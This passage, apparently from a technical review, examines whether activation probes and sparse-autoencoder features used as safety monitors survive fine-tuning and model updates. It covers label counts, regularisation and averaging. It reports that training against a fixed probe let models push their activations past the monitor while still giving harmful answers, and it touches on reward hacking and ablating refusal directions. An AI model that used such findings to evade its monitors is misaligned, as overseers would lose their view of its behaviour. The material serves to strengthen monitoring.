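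*Represented but misread* (2026) found something similar in real post-training. It took probes that read a text's authorship from a base model's activations and applied them to the post-trained versions. At the text's positions, the average loss of separation was at most 0.15 standard deviations at any depth, which would lower an AUROC of 0.90 to about 0.88. The probes transferred less well at the position where the model forms its answer. Copying activations between the checkpoints at the positions after the text also carried over the change post-training made. A monitor that read activations only at the text's positions would have seemed almost unaffected.

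#### Features that fire on different texts

Monitors built from named features have a related problem. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Researchers usually name a feature after the texts that activate it. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on six base models and applied them to the chat versions. Each autoencoder had 65,536 features, of which 100 could be active at once. The variance that the features left unexplained was only about 2–3% higher for the chat models' activations than for the base models', so the old dictionaries still fitted.

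However, the features fired in different places in the two models. On tokens where the models' activations diverged substantially, only 10–50% of the features active in either model were active in both. The base and chat versions of Gemma-2-2B shared only five of their top 64 features, ranked by how much more strongly each responded to harmful prompts than to harmless ones.

The team then used each list to approximate the direction that controls refusals in the chat model, and removed each approximation from the model's activations. The share of safe answers to harmful prompts fell from 100% to about 10% with the chat model's list, but only to about 70% with the base model's. A monitor built on the base model's list would therefore have left out most of the features involved in refusing.

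The overlap of five may exaggerate the change. Base models have no chat format, so the team gave the two models differently formatted prompts and read the activations at different final tokens. Even so, a developer who has named features on a base model should check which texts activate them in the chat model, because a dictionary can still fit the chat model's activations well when the feature names are no longer accurate.

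#### Checking whether the old labels still hold

A developer can check whether the old labels still hold, without using the probe, by running about 100 labelled prompts through the updated model, labelling the new answers and counting how many labels have changed. With 100 prompts, the margin of error on the agreement rate is at most about ten percentage points either way. Raw agreement is misleading when the behaviour is rare. If two models each misbehave on 5% of prompts, their labels can agree on 90% of prompts even if the models never misbehave on the same one. The developer should therefore include plenty of prompts that were positive for the old model and report kappa as well.

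A separate classifier can do the relabelling instead of people, as in Bakker and Louizos's tests on unsafe replies. But the new probe then learns the classifier's mistakes along with its correct labels.

### Probes used as a training signal

Developers can also use a probe's score to train the model, penalising the model when the probe detects harmful or dishonest text. This training directly favours changes that lower the monitor's score.

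Libon and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, fine-tuned models in this way. When they kept the probe fixed, training moved the activations across the probe's boundary and the penalty fell to zero, but the models still gave harmful answers. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* describes the same result and adds that the activations still encoded harmfulness linearly. An operator who kept the fixed probe as a monitor would stop seeing alarms and might conclude that the model had become safe.

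Probes that the team updated continuously during training worked much better. Harmful answers became much less common, and in a separate experiment a model's honesty under pressure to lie rose from 0.47 to 0.63–0.75. The models' general abilities changed little. Libon and colleagues then fitted linear probes from scratch on the trained models. Their AUROC was 0.85–0.90 for harmfulness (0.88–0.89 before training) and 0.98–0.99 for dishonesty (0.99 before training).

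The models trained against harmfulness probes behaved less reassuringly than those figures suggest, often reinterpreting a harmful request as a harmless one or producing garbled text instead of refusing. The new probes also had labelled examples from the same distribution as the training data, so their AUROC shows that the information was still present but not that an old monitor would have found it.

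#### How the score enters training

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, found that the damage to the original probe depends on how training uses its score. If gradients flow through the score, training can lower it by changing the activations for the same text. If the score is used only as a reward, training lowers it mainly by changing which texts the model writes. Their reinforcement-learning experiments studied reward hacking, where a model earns a high reward without doing the task properly. Gradients through the score badly degraded the original probe even though the hacking stopped, but refitting a linear probe restored detection. Without such gradients, the original probe stayed largely reliable.

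They also computed the score from a frozen copy of the initial model, reading text written by the model being trained. In Libon and colleagues' harmfulness setting, this reduced harmful answers more than continuously updated probes did at the same level of general ability, and it did less damage to monitoring. A frozen copy can work even though a fixed probe fails, because training can change the activations that the probe reads, whereas the frozen copy's activations change only if the text does.

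#### When a linear refit fails

A signal can still be present when a refit linear probe fails to detect it. Fel and colleagues used a method called LEACE to remove linear information about the background from one layer of a bird-classifying image model during training. At that layer, the original probe for the background had an AUROC of 0.44 and a refit linear probe 0.59, but a nonlinear probe scored above 0.98. Two layers later, linear probes worked again.

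This can happen because LEACE makes the mean activations of the two classes equal but leaves differences in how the activations spread. Suppose both classes have a mean of zero on two coordinates. In one class, the first coordinate has a standard deviation of 2 and the second has a standard deviation of 1, and in the other class these are reversed. No weighted sum of the coordinates separates the classes, but the difference between the squared coordinates partly does. Later layers can compute such squares and turn the information back into a linear direction.

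Fel and colleagues propose five levels of monitoring: reuse the old probe, refit a linear one, fit a nonlinear one, read another layer, and use another model. Each level allows one more part of the monitor to change, so a developer can work through them in order before deciding that a signal has disappeared. In some of their image experiments, the nonlinear probe also failed, which suggests that training had erased the information from that layer.

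People disagree about whether developers should train against probes at all. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz has called training on interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique", because a model may learn to evade the tools used to audit it. Libon and colleagues regard their results as evidence against an absolute ban but leave open what stronger optimisation would do. A developer can learn little from a quiet probe if the model was trained to keep it quiet, so the developer should test the model with a newly fitted probe and labelled examples that were not used in the training.

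### How many labels a new probe needs

The number of labels needed depends on the task, the model and the type of probe. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, measured this on 20 base models with between 32 and a million labels. They built six difficult datasets from pairs of texts that differ only in the words that decide the label. One pair consists of a question about how to print convincing banknotes at home and a question about how to print convincing stage money.

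They define a probe's error as E = 1 − AUROC. With plenty of labels, the error levels off at a floor that depends on the number of parameters N, in billions:

E(N) = A·N^(−α)

For the Qwen2.5 models on a task of telling true statements from false ones, A was 0.15 and α was 0.22, so doubling the model's size lowered the floor by about 14%. With D labels, the expected error is

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · B / (B + D√N)

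where B is about 3,400. The second term is the part of the distance from chance (0.5) to the floor that the probe has not yet covered. A probe covers half the distance with B/√N labels, so a model four times as large needs half as many. The formula gives these AUROCs:

| Model size | 1,000 labels | 10,000 labels | 100,000 labels | Unlimited labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
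| 7 billion | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 72 billion | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

The formula's typical error is 0.03 and its largest is 0.115. It describes a probe that reads every token at every layer, a design Anthropic introduced with its two-stage classifier system. A linear probe on the last token needs fewer labels to reach its floor, but that floor is often higher. For Qwen2.5-32B, the every-token probe overtook the linear probe at about 9,100 labels, close to the 9,300 that Wu and Wei predicted from smaller models.

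These numbers are far larger than the few dozen labels a new probe needed to match a transferred one in Alpman and Altun's tests. The datasets explain much of the difference. On several public safety datasets, a last-token probe on Qwen2.5-7B was already close to its best performance with 32 labels, often because the words alone revealed the answer. A monitor that has to distinguish banknotes from stage money needs many more labels.

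A developer can use the formulas to plan the monitor for a larger successor before collecting any labels. Wu and Wei fitted them to at least three smaller models from a family and predicted the probe's error on the next size up. The predictions were within 0.02 of the measured error in 72% of cases and within 0.05 in 97%. A miss of 0.02 is small for a probe with an AUROC of 0.80 but large for one at 0.94, where it is a third of the gap to a perfect score. The formulas also need new constants for each family and task, and they predict AUROC, not detection at a strict threshold. The experiments used only base models, so a developer would have to check the predictions on chat models.

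Developers training a monitor for rare behaviour are usually short of positive examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to detect spam and dishonesty. With one to ten positive examples, adding many negative examples worked better on average than using equal numbers of both. Adding positive examples written by a language model helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones, though too many generated examples made the probe worse. These findings are useful after an update that changes the model's behaviour, when a developer may have thousands of ordinary answers and only a few bad ones.

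### Mean-difference and logistic probes

The probe that scores highest on the current model may not last the longest. Logistic regression can give a lot of weight to directions with little variance, because even a small difference between the classes is easy to detect there, but these directions correspond least well between models.

Suppose harmful and benign activations differ by 3 on average along one direction, with a standard deviation of 3 in each class, and by 0.3 along another, with a standard deviation of 0.3. Each direction separates the classes by one standard deviation. The best linear probe divides each difference by the variance along that direction, which gives weights of 0.33 and 3.33 and an AUROC of 0.84. A mean-difference probe uses weights of 3 and 0.3, so it almost ignores the second direction and gets 0.76. Now suppose an update removes the difference between the classes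 along the second direction but leaves the variation within each class. The first probe falls to 0.69, because the second direction still affects its score as much as the first but no longer separates the classes. The mean-difference probe stays at 0.76.

Alpman and Altun tested the whole range between these two kinds of probe. They calculated the weights as

w(γ) = [(1 − γ)Σ + γvI]⁻¹ Δμ

where Δμ is the difference between the class means, Σ is the covariance within the classes, v is the average variance of a coordinate and I is the identity matrix. With γ near 0, the probe corrects fully for the variance of each direction. With γ = 1, it is the mean-difference probe. The table shows the AUROC after they rotated each probe into another model.

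| What the probe separates | γ = 0.001 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 1 | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful and benign requests | 0.940 | 0.964 | 0.973 | 0.978 | 0.978 |
| Unsafe and safe XSTest prompts | 0.866 | 0.898 | 0.930 | 0.970 | 0.911 |
| True and false answers | 0.602 | 0.739 | 0.813 | 0.824 | 0.802 |
| Hard and easy maths problems | 0.608 | 0.614 | 0.669 | 0.776 | 0.705 |

Transfer improved with every increase in γ on all four tasks. However, the mean-difference probe (γ = 1) can do worse on the model it was trained on. On true and false answers, raising γ from 0.9 to 1 improved transfer slightly but lowered the AUROC of probes used on the model they were trained on from 0.93 to 0.87. Logistic probes are usually tuned by cross-validation on the current model, which selects for accuracy on that model and so regularises too weakly for transfer.

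Corrected probes are unstable even on a single model, which partly explains the difference. When Alpman and Altun split the training examples in half and fitted a probe to each half, the two mean-difference directions had an average cosine of 0.78 to 0.97, depending on the task. For probes corrected with γ = 0.3, the average cosine was below 0.2.

More training data did not remove the disadvantage, although Alpman and Altun had predicted that more data would shrink it. On true and false answers with γ = 0.1, a larger training set raised the probe's AUROC on the model it was trained on from 0.83 to 0.89, but lowered its AUROC after transfer, from 0.72 to 0.62. The extra examples apparently helped the probe use details specific to the original model. A developer who collects more labels may therefore get a monitor that works better on the current model but needs replacing sooner.

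Logistic probes still did better than mean-difference probes on a prompt-injection test with unfamiliar wording, scoring 0.94 against 0.89 after transfer with the same varied anchors. The comparisons also involve moves between separate models, which change the activations far more than ordinary fine-tuning does. Shire and Kim's results on updates to a single model also suggest an advantage for mean-difference probes. Weaker regularisation led to a larger worst-case fall in AUROC, and strong regularisation brings a logistic probe closer to the mean-difference direction. It is sensible to train both kinds, compare them on the current model, and choose the mean-difference probe if it performs nearly as well.

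### Which checkpoint to train on

A company may turn one base model into several products, and a single probe trained on the base model could serve all of them. Tsatsos found that using the base model's probe unchanged, instead of refitting it on each successor, lowered AUROC by 0.006 to 0.034 across four reasoning models and four chat models.

Probes fitted much earlier in training can also keep working. Liu and colleagues fitted their multi-layer neural-network probe to Apertus-8B after 400,000 steps of pretraining, and it still had a modest AUROC of 0.74 at the final checkpoint, after 2.6 million steps.

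Base-model probes are a worse choice for monitors that read the model's answer. In *Represented but misread*, they transferred less well at that position, and the authorship signal there became harder to read even for newly trained probes. In four of the six model families, probes trained and tested on the post-trained version did worse on at least one set of texts than probes trained and tested on the base version. A base model also can't supply labels for behaviour that it acquires later, such as refusing.

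For a chat model that will receive many small updates, a checkpoint taken after supervised fine-tuning looks like the better one to train a monitor on. In the OLMo 3 models that Heidari and colleagues studied, the direction for recognising tests hardly moved after that stage, though this is only indirect evidence about monitors. A direct test would train one probe on each checkpoint and run both on the same later updates.

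### Averaging probes from several models

How much a developer gains by averaging transferred probes depends on how independent their errors are. Suppose that k probe directions each have a cosine of c with the ideal direction and that their errors are independent. The average then has a cosine of about

c / √(c² + (1 − c²)/k)

with the ideal direction. If c is 0.28, roughly the average for probes that Alpman and Altun rotated with 600 anchors, two probes together reach 0.38 and three reach 0.45. Real errors are partly shared, so the actual gain is smaller.

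In their tests, averaging rotated mean-difference probes from other model families raised AUROC by 0.018 for true and false answers, 0.012 for maths problems, 0.006 for XSTest and 0.004 for harmful requests. Adding a second family helped more than adding a third. The gains are small, but averaging also removes the need to choose a source model, which is hard without labels. The average matched the best single source, picked after seeing the results, on two tasks and came within 0.011 of it on the other two.

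A single logistic probe trained on pooled data from all the source models was less consistent than averaging. It did better on true and false answers, reaching 0.85, but worse on XSTest and maths problems.

Like an averaged probe, the multi-day decoder that Rule and colleagues fitted to mouse neurons combined information from several versions of a changing code. But they fitted it to data from every day it had to decode, whereas an averaged probe uses no labels from the new model. A developer could try averaging probes from the last few versions of one model. The benefit may be smaller than from averaging across model families, because errors from successive versions are probably more alike.

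### Anchor-based probes under fine-tuning

Angle-based probes also kept more of their performance than standard probes did when a single model was fine-tuned or quantised. Bakker and Louizos trained the probes on XSTest for Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, then fine-tuned the models on refusals with LoRA and QLoRA without changing the probes.

The advantage probably comes in part from running the anchors through the updated model again, because movement shared by the anchors and the monitored texts then partly cancels out of the angles between them. Reading every layer also seems to help, since probes that used angles to anchors at only one layer were less robust than those that used all the layers.

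The design loses little accuracy on an unchanged model. For detecting unsafe replies, adding anchors lowered AUROC from 0.965 to 0.949 on BeaverTails and from 0.886 to 0.875 on Toxic-chat. Anchors helped in predicting whether a maths solution would be correct, where the anchored probe scored 0.818 and the standard probe 0.779. The gap was wider when the probes were tested on a different set of maths problems on the same model, at 0.753 and 0.630. On unfamiliar safety data the two were about equal.

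The evidence on updates so far covers only one monitored property and two models of the same family. Because the design needs much more memory than a linear probe, a developer who already stores labelled prompts may find it simpler to keep a linear probe and refit it after each update.
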